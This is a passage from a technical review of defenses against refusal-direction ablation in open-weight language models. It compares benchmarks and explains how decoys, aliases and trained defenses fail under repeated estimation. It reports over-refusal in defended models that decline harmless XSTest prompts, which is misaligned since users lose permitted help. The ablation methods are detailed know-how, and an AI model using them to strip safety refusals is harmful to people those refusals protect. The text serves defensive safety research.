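In the earlier example, suppose a change to the embeddings moves the hidden state four times as far along the first axis as along the second. For the largest shifts that training can withstand, the best readout is proportional to (3/16, 1). Ablating the difference in means leaves 76% of the readout's squared length, compared with 64% after ordinary training. Embedding-space training could therefore make ablation less effective, as it seems to in Llama 2.

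But the same argument applies to LAT, whose shifts pass through ten layers before reaching layer 14. The toy model predicts that ablation becomes more or less effective depending on the choice of A, so it doesn't really predict either result until someone measures how shifts at the embeddings and at layer 4 spread through Llama 2.

### How the first word of a refusal could set the geometry

In August 2026, Labunets proposed an explanation that doesn't involve perturbations. Safety training usually pairs many different harmful prompts with refusals that begin the same way. This could push the hidden states for all those prompts in the same direction.

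The argument starts at the last layer, where the model compares its hidden state h with an output vector for every token in its vocabulary. If training wants the first token of the reply to be r, the gradient of the loss with respect to h is

Wp − w_r

where w_r is the output vector for r, W is the matrix of all output vectors, and p is the list of probabilities the model currently gives to each token. Wp is therefore the average output vector, weighted by those probabilities. Training moves against the gradient, so it pulls h toward w_r and away from the tokens the model would otherwise produce. When every refusal starts with "I", every prompt gets a pull toward the same output vector.

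Labunets measures how varied these pulls are by the stable rank of the first tokens, which is 1 divided by the most common token's share of the refusals. This formula comes from a matrix in which each refusal is a row with a 1 in the column for its first token and zeros elsewhere. Each row has only one 1, so the columns are perpendicular, and the squared singular values are the numbers of refusals that start with each token. The stable rank is the sum of these values divided by the largest.

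For example, if 60 of 80 refusals start with "I", the stable rank is 80/60, or 1.33, whether the other 20 share one opening or have 20 different ones. Adding a few unusual refusals to a dataset would therefore change the stable rank little if most of the others still began the same way.

These rows describe only the training targets. The gradient also depends on the model's predictions and on every layer it passes back through. Labunets proves that multiplying by an invertible matrix can change the stable rank by at most a factor of the square of the matrix's condition number, which is the ratio of the most to the least it can stretch a vector. Over many layers this bound becomes too loose to be useful, and in a real transformer the matrix differs from prompt to prompt. Experiments are needed to show whether variety in the targets reaches the middle layers.

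### Tests in OLMo 2 1B

The first experiments kept the weights of OLMo 2 1B frozen. Labunets took 80 harmful prompts that the model refused with replies beginning with "I", and paired them with refusals that used between 1 and 16 different first tokens. The stable rank of the gradients rose with the number of different first tokens. In all nine settings, it was 1.93 to 2.47 times as high at layer 7 as at the last layer.

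Training changes weights that many prompts share, so a gradient isn't the same as a change in hidden states. Labunets therefore took one very small training step for each prompt, measured how its hidden state moved, and then restored the weights. Steps toward refusals moved the states along the refusal direction at layer 7, while steps toward harmful answers or random English words moved them the opposite way. The stable ranks of these movements were close to those of the refusal differences.

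These results fit the theory, but they come from a model that had already learned to refuse. In such a model, a step that makes refusal more likely should move hidden states along whatever direction controls refusal, however that direction first arose. The match was also weaker for the other directions. At layer 7, the overlap between the movements and the remaining variation in refusal depended more on the prompt dataset than on whether the target was a refusal.

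Labunets next selected sets of 80 prompts whose refusals in the dataset had more varied openings. The hidden states for these sets had a higher stable rank, and ablation produced a smaller increase in harmful answers but only a slightly smaller drop in refusals. Because the weights were frozen, these differences must have come from the prompts, which might have covered a wider range of topics, and not from the wording of the dataset's refusals. The model's own refusals also remained much less varied than those in the dataset.

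The fine-tuning experiment on chemistry questions provides better evidence because it kept the prompts fixed and varied only the refusals. When the refusals had more varied openings, the stable rank was higher, mostly in the middle and later layers, and ablation had a weaker effect.

Labunets also tracked two of the conditions during training. Ablation lowered the refusal rate by at most 55 percentage points with 8 openings and 37.5 points with 16. In both cases the effect peaked briefly and then declined, although the set of openings stayed the same. The effect therefore depends on the number of training steps as well as the wording, so a comparison between two finished models could depend on when their training stopped.

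This is a small study of one model with a billion parameters. It computed each vector from the same prompts it used to test ablation. It also ablated only one vector at a time, and removing several might suppress even the more varied refusals. The theory covers only the first token of refusals learned through supervised training, but Llama 2 learned to refuse partly through reinforcement learning, which has a different objective.

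### Longer refusals in Llama 2

Changing the wording of refusals also has a large effect in Llama 2 7B. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) trained models, without perturbations, to give longer refusals that provide a neutral overview of the topic, decline, and then explain the ethical reasons. They used 4,289 harmful prompts with these refusals and 5,711 harmless prompts with ordinary answers. For each model, they then searched across layers and token positions for the vector whose removal reduced refusal most while keeping at least 70% of replies coherent.

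| Model | Released model after ablation | Model with longer refusals after ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 20.7% | 92.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 15.1% | 90.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 13.6% | 96.7% |

The figures are refusal rates on 550 harmful questions. The released Llama 2 refused 20.7% of them, close to the 20.4% in the study by Abbas and colleagues, which used different questions and judges. Longer refusals raised this rate by 72 points. When Abbas and colleagues ablated each model's own vector, embedding-space training raised the rate by about 18 points and LAT lowered it by 3.5 points.

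The longer refusals start with words about the topic, so their openings probably vary much more than those of standard refusals, as the theory from Labunets requires. But the model also refuses later in the reply, so a vector computed before the reply starts might miss a decision the model makes after the overview. The judge also classified replies as safe or unsafe, so a harmless overview with no refusal after it could count as a refusal. The main comparison is with the released models, which had none of this extra training, so part of the difference could come from the extra training itself.

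Abu Shairah and colleagues argue that longer refusals spread the safety signal over more dimensions. They compared the distance between the average harmful and harmless hidden states before and after ablation, but did not measure a spectrum. This distance fell from 112.0 to 83.3 in the released Llama 2, and from 74.6 to 61.0 in the model with longer refusals. They suggest that the smaller drop explains why the second model kept refusing. But the released model refused far less often after ablation, even though its distance was still larger than the second model's had been before ablation, so this distance can't be what determines refusal here.

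### Does wording explain the Llama 2 results?

Among the three Llama 2 models from Abbas and colleagues, those with a higher stable rank refused more often after their own vectors were ablated, which matches the pattern that Labunets found. With only three models, this is weak evidence for the theory.

The vector swaps contradict part of the theory. Labunets argues that a higher stable rank protects a model because refusal occupies more directions than a single vector can remove. The embedding-trained model has the highest stable rank, yet ablating one vector, taken from the LAT model, left it refusing only 13.7% of requests. Its high stable rank seems to indicate that the difference in means poorly estimates the direction that matters for refusal, not that refusal has many separate directions.

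Wording also can't easily explain why the two adapters differ, because they were probably trained on the same text. The theory could still explain how stable rank affects ablation, but not why LAT lowered stable rank and embedding-space training raised it.

Perturbations and wording might also combine to concentrate refusal. Suppose the model chooses only between "I" and "Sure" as the first word of its reply. By the gradient formula, training then pulls the hidden state along the difference between the two output vectors, with a strength of 1 minus the probability of "I". The pull is only 0.01 when the model gives "I" a probability of 0.99, but a perturbation that lowers the probability to 0.2 raises the pull to 0.8. Perturbation training could therefore keep strengthening a direction set by the wording long after ordinary training would have stopped. The same should happen with embedding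 shifts, so this theory doesn't explain the difference between the adapters either.

Varying wording and perturbation separately could distinguish these explanations. Researchers could train six adapters from the same model on the same prompts, one for each combination of perturbation (none, embedding shifts or hidden-state shifts) and number of refusal openings (one or sixteen). If wording sets the geometry, stable rank should depend mainly on the number of openings. If hidden-state shifts concentrate refusal on their own, LAT should lower the stable rank with either one opening or sixteen.

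## Benchmarks of resistance to directional ablation

The Llama 2 results cover only three versions of one model. In two larger benchmarks, researchers ablated each model's own refusal vector and reported attack success rates, so lower numbers mean more resistance. Their results differ widely for latent adversarial training (LAT) on Llama 3 8B. Yu and colleagues (ICLR 2025) found that 45.0% of attacks succeeded, while Muhamed and colleagues (September 2026) found that 6.8% did.

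### What perturbations add to refusal training

Yu and colleagues tested three chat models on 400 harmful requests, half from HarmBench and half from AdvBench. Three automated judges scored the replies, and the table shows the average attack success rate after ablation.

| Training | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (model as released) | 53.3% | 85.6% | 92.8% |
| Refusal training | 50.8% | 70.0% | 44.2% |
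| R2D2 | 43.9% | 44.6% | not tested |
| Embedding-space training (CAT) | 36.5% | 67.2% | 64.4% |
| LAT | 45.0% | not tested | not tested |
| ReFAT | 10.4% | 21.1% | 18.8% |

Unlike the Llama 2 comparison, the Gemma comparison includes refusal training as a control. This training uses the same prompts and refusals as embedding-space training but no perturbations. It reduced the attack success rate from 92.8% in the released model to 44.2%, whereas embedding-space training reduced it only to 64.4%.

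Compared with refusal training, embedding-space training lowered attack success by 14.3 points in Llama and 2.8 points in Mistral, and raised it by 20.2 points in Gemma. With 400 requests, the standard error of such a difference is about 3.5 points, so the choice of requests probably doesn't explain the Llama and Gemma results. But each result comes from a single training run, and the three effects average almost zero. The perturbations may not be the only cause of these differences, because embedding-space training also pushes the model away from specific harmful answers, which refusal training doesn't do.

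The LAT model did 8.3 points better than the released Llama 3 and 8.5 points worse than the embedding-trained one. Abbas and colleagues also found that embedding-space training gave the most resistance to a model's own vector, but in their study that vector was weak. Yu and colleagues did not test vectors from other models, so the 36.5% for their embedding-trained model may overstate its resistance too. Their LAT result also doesn't isolate the effect of perturbing hidden states, because Sheshadri and colleagues, who trained the model, also perturbed the embeddings and used different training data.

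Only refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT) greatly reduced attack success in all three models. It differs from refusal training only in removing the refusal direction during part of the training, so comparing the two isolates the effect of that change better than any other comparison in the table. Directional ablation is also the easiest test for ReFAT, because it is nearly the same intervention that the model trained against. Ablation still affected the tone of the opening in sample replies from the Llama model. One reply began with a playful remark about the request and then refused it.

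### LAT on six models

Muhamed and colleagues ran their benchmark to compare their decoy defense with methods that retrain the model. For Llama 3 they used publicly available versions of the trained defenses, and for five other models they trained the defenses themselves. The table gives the attack success rate after ablation and two measures of usefulness before ablation. The XSTest score is the share of XSTest's harmless prompts that the model fully answers, and MT-Bench scores run from 1 to 10. Each cell gives the released model's result first, then the LAT model's.

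| Model | Attack success after ablation | XSTest | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 85.1% → 6.8% | 94.8% → 20.8% | 7.89 → 7.52 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 66.5% → 0.0% | 80.4% → 51.2% | 8.35 → 8.40 |
| Mistral 7B | 86.3% → 4.2% | 94.0% → 63.6% | 7.51 → 7.64 |
| GLM-4 9B | 87.0% → 59.2% | 96.8% → 84.4% | 7.78 → 7.67 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 84.9% → 0.0% | 98.0% → 0.4% | 7.92 → 1.00 |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.7% → 0.0% | 94.8% → 0.0% | 6.78 → 2.35 |

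LAT made Yi and Qwen3 unusable. The Yi model fully answered only one of the 250 XSTest prompts and got the lowest possible score on MT-Bench. Its score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, stayed at 71.3%, so a benchmark that reports only MMLU would miss this failure. Yu and colleagues counted at most 15 refusals on 5,700 MMLU questions in any of their models, but this is only weak reassurance for the same reason. They did not run that count on the LAT model.

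Muhamed and colleagues' choice of training settings may have made LAT look more resistant and less useful than it would under other settings. For each model, they tried several settings and reported the one with the lowest attack success after ablation, without requiring a minimum rate of compliance with harmless requests. When tuning their own decoy defense, they tried to keep the loss of compliance below 20 points. A weaker LAT setting might have left Yi and Qwen3 usable, though probably less resistant. In GLM-4, attack success was still 59.2% under the most resistant setting they tried.

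Results for the other trained defenses also varied between models. On Llama 3, attack success after ablation was 4.4% for ReFAT and 1.1% for circuit breakers, the representation-rerouting method of Zou and colleagues. On Mistral, it was 57.6% for ReFAT, compared with 21.1% in the benchmark by Yu and colleagues. Muhamed and colleagues' ReFAT version of Mistral answered 41.5% of harmful requests without any attack, about the same as the released model. It had apparently not learned to refuse, so its result reflects that training run more than the method.

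Some of the lowest rates probably reflect damaged replies. The circuit-breaker version of Yi answered 50.3% of harmful requests before ablation and 0.0% afterward. Deleting a refusal direction shouldn't make a model refuse more, so the ablation probably stopped it from producing usable replies. Muhamed and colleagues also found that a single round of ablation on Llama 3 lowered the released model's MT-Bench score only from 7.89 to 7.47, but lowered the circuit-breaker model's from 7.73 to 5.40 and the ReFAT model's from 7.37 to 2.46. They did not measure this for LAT.

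### Why the benchmarks disagree about Llama 3

Muhamed and colleagues found attack success 31.8 points higher than Yu and colleagues did on the released Llama 3, but 38.2 points lower on the LAT model. The two benchmarks almost agree on the released Mistral, at 85.6% and 86.3%. A stronger attack or more lenient judges in one study would shift all the results in the same direction, so neither alone explains the disagreement.

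XSTest scores for the LAT model differ even more, at 98.0% and 20.8%. The studies differ in several ways that could matter:

| | Yu and colleagues | Muhamed and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| LAT model | Released version, not identified further | Released version, not identified further |
| Prompts used to compute the vectors | 500 harmful, 500 harmless | 128 harmful, 128 harmless |
| Component along the vector after ablation | Harmless average | Zero |
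| Harmful test requests | HarmBench and AdvBench | HarmBench and JailbreakBench |
| Judges for harmful answers | HarmBench classifier, Llama Guard 2, StrongREJECT (small Gemma version) | The same three, with StrongREJECT run on GPT-4o |
| XSTest | 100 prompts, scored by the same three judges | 250 prompts, scored by GPT-4o, with partial refusals counted as failures |

#### Judges and test requests

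Differences between the judges for harmful answers can't account for the whole gap. Only one of the three judges clearly differs between the studies, and because each study averages the three scores, that judge could change the average by at most 33.3 points.

The test requests are also an unlikely cause. Muhamed and colleagues found an average attack success rate of 5.9% for the LAT model on HarmBench. Yu and colleagues took half their requests from HarmBench and half from AdvBench. If the model's rate on their HarmBench half was similar, its rate on the AdvBench half would have to be about 84% to produce their overall rate of 45.0%. That would be surprising, because Sheshadri and colleagues generated their training requests from AdvBench examples, so the LAT model should be especially good at refusing such requests.

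#### The value that ablation leaves behind

The reset value is a more plausible cause. If harmless prompts in Llama 3 lie between zero and the harmful prompts, resetting to zero pushes states further from refusal than resetting to the harmless average. That could explain why Muhamed and colleagues, who reset to zero, found higher attack success on the released model. The same push might take a retrained model so far outside its usual range that it stops giving usable answers, which would lower attack success on the LAT model. The fall in the ReFAT model's MT-Bench score fits this explanation, as do the readable refusals that Yu and colleagues show from their ablated ReFAT model.

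Details of the ablation can substantially change results on ordinary chat models. In *Centered Ablation*, Dang and Ngo (2026) edited only the output of the last layer in eight models. Hidden states there cluster around a point far from zero, and the refusal vector often points partly toward that cluster. Ablation then also changes replies to harmless prompts, and a smaller part of the vector distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones. On Llama 3.2 3B, plain ablation had an attack success rate of 10%. The rate rose to 57% when they removed the part of the vector shared with the average harmless state.

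Dang and Ngo also found that plain ablation turned half of Gemma 2 9B's replies into repetition. Two standard safety judges scored these replies in opposite ways, which was enough to create a false effect of 46 points. Both Llama 3 benchmarks average several judges, so broken replies could have raised or lowered their results. But Dang and Ngo did not test LAT models or edit earlier layers, so their results only make this explanation more plausible.

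The reset value can't explain the XSTest gap, because both studies ran XSTest without ablation.

#### Scoring and model versions

The XSTest gap is too large to come from the choice of prompts. A score of 20.8% on 250 prompts means the LAT model fully answered 52 of them. Yu and colleagues reported 98% on only 100 of the prompts. Even if those 100 included all 52, the model would have scored 52% by the same standard. The two studies must have scored the replies differently or tested models that behave differently.

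Scoring could explain the gap. A polite refusal to answer a harmless question is a safe reply, so if the judges that Yu and colleagues used counted every safe reply as compliance, a model that refused everything would score close to 100%. ReFAT shows a similar gap, scoring 97.6% in their study and 60.4% in the one by Muhamed and colleagues, while the released Llama 3 scored well in both. We would expect this pattern if the judges in the Yu study missed refusals. But R2D2 lowered Mistral's XSTest score in that study from 92.4% to 80.0%, so the judges seem to have detected at least some refusals.

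Another possibility is that the studies tested different LAT models. Sheshadri and colleagues list four jailbreak-resistant LAT versions of Llama 3 8B on Hugging Face, and neither benchmark specifies which one it used. A version that refused more often would explain both the low XSTest score and the low attack success that Muhamed and colleagues found, but not the gap for the released model.

General knowledge scores provide a weak clue. Sheshadri and colleagues reported an MMLU drop of 2.5 points, which is close to Yu and colleagues' 2.1 points but not to Muhamed and colleagues' 0.3. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that their LAT models complied with 99.8% of harmless requests written to resemble harmful ones. This seems hard to reconcile with 20.8% on XSTest, but they used different prompts and counted refusals by searching for set phrases.

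The published details don't establish the cause of either gap. To find it, researchers would need to run both kinds of ablation on the same LAT model and give the same replies to both sets of judges. They could check separately whether the scoring is responsible by using XSTest replies collected without ablation.

### Over-refusal and apparent resistance

Of the four LAT models that remained usable in the benchmark by Muhamed and colleagues, GLM-4 answered the most harmless prompts and was by far the most vulnerable to ablation. It fully answered 84.4% of the harmless XSTest prompts, and 59.2% of attacks on it succeeded. The other three models answered 20.8% to 63.6% of the harmless prompts, and fewer than 7% of attacks on each succeeded.

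LAT's apparent resistance may come partly from over-refusal, but the evidence is weak. Even if resistance and over-refusal were unrelated, the same one of the four models would rank highest on both a quarter of the time. The other three models also don't follow the pattern, since Llama 3 answered the fewest harmless prompts of the three but was slightly more vulnerable to ablation than Gemma 2 and Mistral.

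ReFAT results from the same benchmark provide some further support for a link between low attack success rates and over-refusal. The three ReFAT models that lost the most XSTest compliance (Llama 3, Yi and Gemma 2) all had attack success rates below 8%. Mistral and GLM-4 kept nearly all of their compliance or improved slightly, and more than half of the attacks on them succeeded. Qwen3 is an exception, with 97.2% compliance and an attack success rate of 8.4%.

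#### How over-refusal can defeat the measurement

A model that refuses everything can resist ablation because its refusal signal cancels out when researchers subtract the average hidden state for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones to find the direction to ablate. Suppose the first coordinate of a hidden state represents harmfulness and the second represents refusal. In a normal model, harmful prompts might average (6, 5) and harmless ones (1, 0). The difference is (5, 5), and ablating that direction changes the harmful average to (0.5, −0.5), which removes the refusal signal.

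If the model also refuses harmless prompts, their average might be (1, 5). The difference is now (5, 0), which contains no refusal signal. Ablating it changes the harmful average to (0, 5), and the model continues to refuse. The refusal signal is no stronger than before and still lies along a single direction, but taking the difference in means doesn't reveal it.

This could explain the perfect scores of Yi and Qwen3, if those models refused nearly everything. It is less convincing for Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Mistral, whose MT-Bench scores show that they still answered ordinary questions. If the vectors came from ordinary harmless prompts, the difference should have kept most of the refusal signal. These models might instead have learned several cues for refusal, such as particular dangerous words, which one average direction doesn't fully capture. This would cause over-refusal on XSTest and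 could make them harder to attack with a single vector.

#### Counting both kinds of error

A simple way to account for over-refusal is to subtract the attack success rate after ablation from the XSTest compliance rate. A model scores 0 if it answers everything or refuses everything, and 100 if it answers every harmless prompt and no harmful ones.

| Model | Released | After LAT |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, tested by Yu and colleagues | 43.9 | 53.0 |
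| Llama 3 8B, tested by Muhamed and colleagues | 9.7 | 14.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 13.9 | 51.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 7.7 | 59.4 |
| GLM-4 9B | 9.8 | 25.2 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 13.1 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.1 | 0.0 |

By this measure, the two benchmarks' results for LAT on Llama 3 are much closer. LAT raises the score by 9.1 points in one and 4.3 in the other, while ReFAT raises it by 43.3 and 46.3. Some of this agreement may be luck, given the doubts about how Yu and colleagues scored XSTest, but neither benchmark suggests that LAT greatly improved Llama 3's ability to refuse selectively.

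The gains in Gemma 2 and Mistral are much larger. The Mistral LAT model fully answered 63.6% of harmless prompts that looked dangerous, while only 4.2% of attacks succeeded after ablation. Blanket refusal could explain that difference only if ablation itself made the model refuse more or stop giving usable replies. This remains possible because the first figure was measured without ablation and the second with it, and neither study ran XSTest on ablated models.

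Papers often cite attack success rates without reporting how often the ablated model complies with harmless requests. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026), for example, summarizes ReFAT's result on Llama 3 as a reduction from 53% to 10%. Without a measure of harmless compliance, a low rate shows only that the ablated model rarely gave harmful answers.

High rates are easier to interpret, because a model that refuses everything or produces gibberish gives no usable harmful answers. So if the judges are accurate, the 59.2% for GLM-4 is good evidence that LAT left that model vulnerable, but we can learn almost nothing from the 0.0% for Yi about how well its refusal withstands ablation.

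## Whether resistance survives when the direction is estimated again

A model may keep refusing after ablation because of a changed mechanism, meaning that no single direction controls its refusals any more. The cause may instead be an estimation failure, where refusal still depends on one direction but the difference in means points somewhere else, so ablation deletes the wrong vector.

Looking for a better vector can help show whether the refusal mechanism changed or the direction was poorly estimated. If deleting another single vector removes refusal, the model still depends on one direction and the original estimate was poor. Abbas and colleagues found such a vector for their embedding-trained Llama 2 by taking it from the LAT model. A gradient search can also find one. If the search fails, the mechanism may have changed, or the search may have missed a better vector.

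Researchers can also delete the first vector, estimate a new one while that deletion is active, and then delete both. Success after several rounds is harder to interpret, because a model with three working refusal directions and a model with one direction that is hard to find could both stop refusing in the third round.

### Decoys that mislead the estimate

The decoy defense of Muhamed and colleagues shows that estimation of the refusal direction can fail while the refusal mechanism stays in place. The defense edits neurons to add a strong decoy signal perpendicular to the refusal direction and leaves all other weights fixed. The decoy grows roughly with the square of the refusal component, so a prompt with three times the component gets about nine times the decoy. Without ablation, Llama 3 8B refused 95% of harmful requests with or without the decoys.

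In the middle layers of three other models, the estimated direction was almost perpendicular to the original refusal direction, with cosines between −0.05 and 0.05. As the number of prompts of each kind rose from 32 to 1,024, attack success on the protected Llama 3 stayed between 6% and 12%, with no upward trend, so the error in the estimated direction is systematic and more data did not correct it.

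Muhamed and colleagues also tried only rotating the refusal direction, which gave little protection. 68% of attacks succeeded, because recomputing the difference in means finds the rotated direction. So if LAT or embedding-space training only rotated the refusal direction, an attack using a vector computed from the retrained model should still work.

### A bound on the overlap

Muhamed and colleagues also prove a limit on how much of the refusal mechanism ablation can reach. Let C be a matrix whose columns are differences between harmful and harmless hidden states, or a single column holding the average difference. Ablation removes the k leading singular directions of C. The refusal subspace is the set of directions that refusal really depends on. Then

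overlap ≤ (refusal signal in C) / σₖ

Here σₖ is the k-th largest singular value of C. The refusal signal is the largest singular value of C after projecting every column onto the refusal subspace. The overlap is the cosine of the smallest angle between the removed directions and the refusal subspace, so 0 means they are perpendicular and 1 means they share a direction.

The bound follows from the SVD, which expresses each removed direction as Cv/σ, where v is a unit vector and σ is the matching singular value. The part of Cv inside the refusal subspace can't be longer than the refusal signal, and dividing by σ gives the bound. The bound uses σₖ because the weakest removed direction has the smallest σ.

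In Llama 3 with one decoy neuron per layer, for example, the two largest measured singular values of the decoy signal were 158.8 and 0.17. If the rest of the contrast has a size of 15 and the refusal signal within it has a size of 10, the largest singular value of C is at least 158.8 − 15 = 143.8. The overlap for one removed direction is then at most 10/143.8 = 0.07. Ablating a direction with that cosine removes 0.07², or about 0.5%, of a refusal signal.

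With two directions removed, the protection mostly disappears. The second singular value of C is at most 0.17 + 15 = 15.17, so the bound is at least 10/15.17 = 0.66. At an overlap of 0.66, ablation could remove 43% of the signal.

Attack success on a single-reader version followed this pattern, rising from 4% with one direction removed to 16% with two, 39% with sixteen and 79% with thirty-two, compared with 80% for the undefended model. Muhamed and colleagues can spread the decoy signal over several directions, but this weakens each one. Dividing a fixed total squared strength equally among four directions makes each half as strong as a single decoy.

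#### Why a small overlap is not enough

The bound limits an angle but does not guarantee that the model will refuse. Suppose the average harmful state has a refusal signal of 5 and a decoy signal of 20. Ablating their combined direction, (5, 20), removes the entire average difference, including the refusal signal. Refusal survives only if that signal also appears somewhere without the matching decoy.

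The nonlinear decoys may create this situation. Ablation in early layers weakens the signal that triggers the decoys, while later layers can write a new refusal signal with little decoy beside it. Muhamed and colleagues do not test this account directly, but their failed designs fit it. When the decoy was always proportional to the refusal signal, 92% of attacks succeeded. Nonlinear decoys in random perpendicular directions only reduced attack success from 85.1% to 72.3%. Attack success fell to 1.8% after the researchers optimized the directions against a simulated ablation.

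A strong perpendicular signal therefore doesn't protect refusal by itself, so the large second component that Abbas and colleagues found in the LAT version of Llama 2 could be present without causing ablation to remove the wrong direction.

### Refusal aliases

*Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) describes another defense aimed at the estimate of the refusal direction. In layers that matter for refusal, Truong edits the matrices that write to the residual stream so that they replace the main refusal components with random vectors, called aliases. Further edits let later layers read the aliases as if they were the original signal. The defense works only if an attacker can't get the unedited model.

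Truong measured refusal with a score that is higher when a model refuses more strongly. The attack computed a new refusal vector after the aliases were in place.

| Model | Released, before → after ablation | With aliases, before → after ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 10.0 → 5.7 | 10.2 → 7.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.1 → −16.0 | 7.2 → −1.3 |

Aliases reduced the loss of refusal in both models but did not prevent it. They also cut Gemma's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, from 56.2% to 33.6%. The harmful-answer rates in the paper seem to come from models without ablation, since the released Llama 3 scores only 2%. The refusal scores therefore can't be compared directly with attack success rates from other studies.

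Aliases also may not withstand a better estimate of the refusal direction. Each coordinate of an alias has a standard deviation of 0.025, so in the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3 the alias is about 0.025 × √4,096 = 1.6 times as long as the component it replaces. The refusal signal is therefore no smaller than before, and recomputing the difference in means could recover its new direction. If the aliases differ between layers, one vector for the whole model would miss many of them, but a separate vector for each layer might not. Truong tested only one kind of attack and acknowledges that iterative searches might get past the defense.

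### Repeated estimation on Llama 3

Muhamed and colleagues estimated and removed the refusal direction in Llama 3 8B for up to eight rounds. They tested the released model, a decoy version with eight groups of readers, and three trained defenses. One of these defenses, RepBend, extends the circuit-breaker method with further penalties on how the model represents harmful text. The table gives attack success rates and MT-Bench conversation scores.

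| Model | Attack success, round 1 | Highest attack success | MT-Bench with no removal | MT-Bench, round 1 | MT-Bench at highest attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 73% | 73% (round 1) | 7.89 | 7.47 | 7.47 |
| RepBend | 4% | 58% (round 7) | 7.69 | 4.00 | 6.62 |
| ReFAT | 3% | 60% (round 7) | 7.37 | 2.46 | 3.46 |
| Decoys | 0% | 65% (round 5) | 7.67 | 7.96 | 6.17 |
| Circuit breakers | 0% | 75% (round 3) | 7.73 | 5.40 | 7.11 |

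All four defenses held in the first round and failed later. We know that the decoy model's low first-round rate comes from a misleading estimate. The trained models showed a similar pattern, so their low first-round rates are not evidence that refusal had spread over many directions.

Circuit breakers give the clearest result. Three rounds of removal raised attack success to the level of the released model, while the conversation score was still 7.11. That version of Llama 3 still depended on a few directions at each layer. Its first-round result partly reflected damage to the model, since the conversation score recovered from 5.40 to 7.19 in round 2. RepBend's score rose even more, from 4.00 to 8.29. In both models, harmful answers increased as text quality recovered.

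ReFAT is harder to judge because its conversation score never rose above 4.40 in any round. A model that writes so badly has little ability to give a useful harmful answer, so the attack success rate of below 10% for six rounds may not show strong resistance. Attack success reached 60% in round 7, but the model's conversation score was only 3.46 in that round, so the result is weak evidence that removing those directions restored normal compliance.

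The highest rates, 58%, 60% and 65%, may also be too close to rank. They are reported as whole numbers, which suggests that each comes from about 100 requests and has a standard error of about 5 points. A separately tuned decoy model reached 75%, although by then its conversation score had fallen to 2.95. In the released model, attack success fell from 73% to 34% by round 4 and then rose again, so a low rate in a middle round doesn't establish resistance.

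Muhamed and colleagues did not include LAT in this test, so readers have to judge from other experiments whether its resistance comes from a changed mechanism or a poor estimate of the direction.

### A second estimator for LAT and embedding-space training

In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) ablated two vectors from each model they tested, the usual difference in means and one found with the gradient search of Wollschläger and colleagues. The table shows attack success on 200 harmful requests after each ablation, and compliance with 50 harmless XSTest prompts without ablation.

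| Training | Llama 3 8B, averaged vector | Llama 3 8B, optimized vector | Llama 3 8B, XSTest | Gemma 2 9B, averaged vector | Gemma 2 9B, optimized vector | Gemma 2 9B, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (as released) | 92.0% | 93.0% | 98% | 60.0% | 44.0% | 100% |
| Refusal training without perturbations | 2.0% | 16.0% | 26% | 42.5% | 22.5% | 100% |
| Embedding-space training (CAT) | 0.0% | 13.5% | 18% | 0.0% | 25.0% | 72% |
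| LAT | 51.5% | 23.5% | 60% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 74% |
| DeepRefusal | 16.0% | 37.5% | 70% | 9.0% | 6.5% | 62% |

After embedding-space training, the averaged vector had a 0% success rate on Gemma 2 9B, but the optimized vector succeeded a quarter of the time, still well below the 44.0% for the released model. The training probably did make refusal harder to remove, though by much less than the test with the averaged vector indicated. The optimized vector also did better than the averaged one on Llama 3, but the trained model answered only 18% of the XSTest prompts, so over-refusal may explain much of its resistance. Refusal training without perturbations gave similar results on Llama 3.

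LAT shows the opposite pattern in Llama 3, where the averaged vector was more than twice as effective as the optimized one. The averaged vector was also more effective in Gemma 2 2B, though to a lesser extent (56.5% against 37.0%). A simple average found a direction that controlled refusal in both LAT models, so their refusal must still depend at least partly on single directions.

The optimized vector did better in all four embedding-trained models, and the averaged vector did better in three of the four LAT models. Some of these differences are tiny, and a gradient search can stop at a poor solution. Still, the pattern resembles the Llama 2 swaps, in which embedding-space training produced a weak averaged vector and LAT produced a strong one. This suggests that the two methods affect how well the difference in means estimates refusal at least as much as they affect refusal itself.

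Gemma 2 9B is an exception for LAT because neither vector removed refusal when ablated. The model answered 74% of the XSTest prompts, so it was not refusing everything. Refusal may have changed more in this model, or both ablations may have damaged its replies. Coalson and Hong do not report text quality after ablation.

### Edits to the weights

Muhamed and colleagues also found that automated weight editing restored compliance in the LAT (82.3%) and ReFAT (85.3%) versions of Llama 3 almost as fully as in the undefended model (88.7%), but not in RepBend (1.3%). Ordinary ablation had an attack success rate of only 6.8% on the LAT model in the same study. Both interventions remove linear directions, so the large gap more likely reflects a poor choice of vector, or damage from ablation, than a change that made refusal stop depending on a few directions.

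These rates are the highest from many attempts, so they make the editing look more effective than a typical attempt would. The researchers flagged cases where the editing greatly changed a model's ordinary output, and they flagged none of these four. But they did not run a full quality test on the edited models, so we can't be sure how useful the restored answers were.

Muhamed and colleagues suggest that RepBend resists because training by gradient descent spreads refusal over many parameters that also do other work, which they call entanglement, and that direct edits such as decoys are easier to find and undo. The results only partly support this, since LAT and ReFAT also use gradient descent, yet both did far worse than the decoys, at 18.0%.

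The training objective may matter more. LAT and ReFAT train the model only to give the right reply, and a model can meet that goal by protecting its existing refusal signal against one kind of disturbance. RepBend and circuit breakers train the hidden states directly, and circuit breakers also held up fairly well, at 24.0%. But the comparison includes only one trained version of each method, which isn't enough to show that the loss caused the difference.

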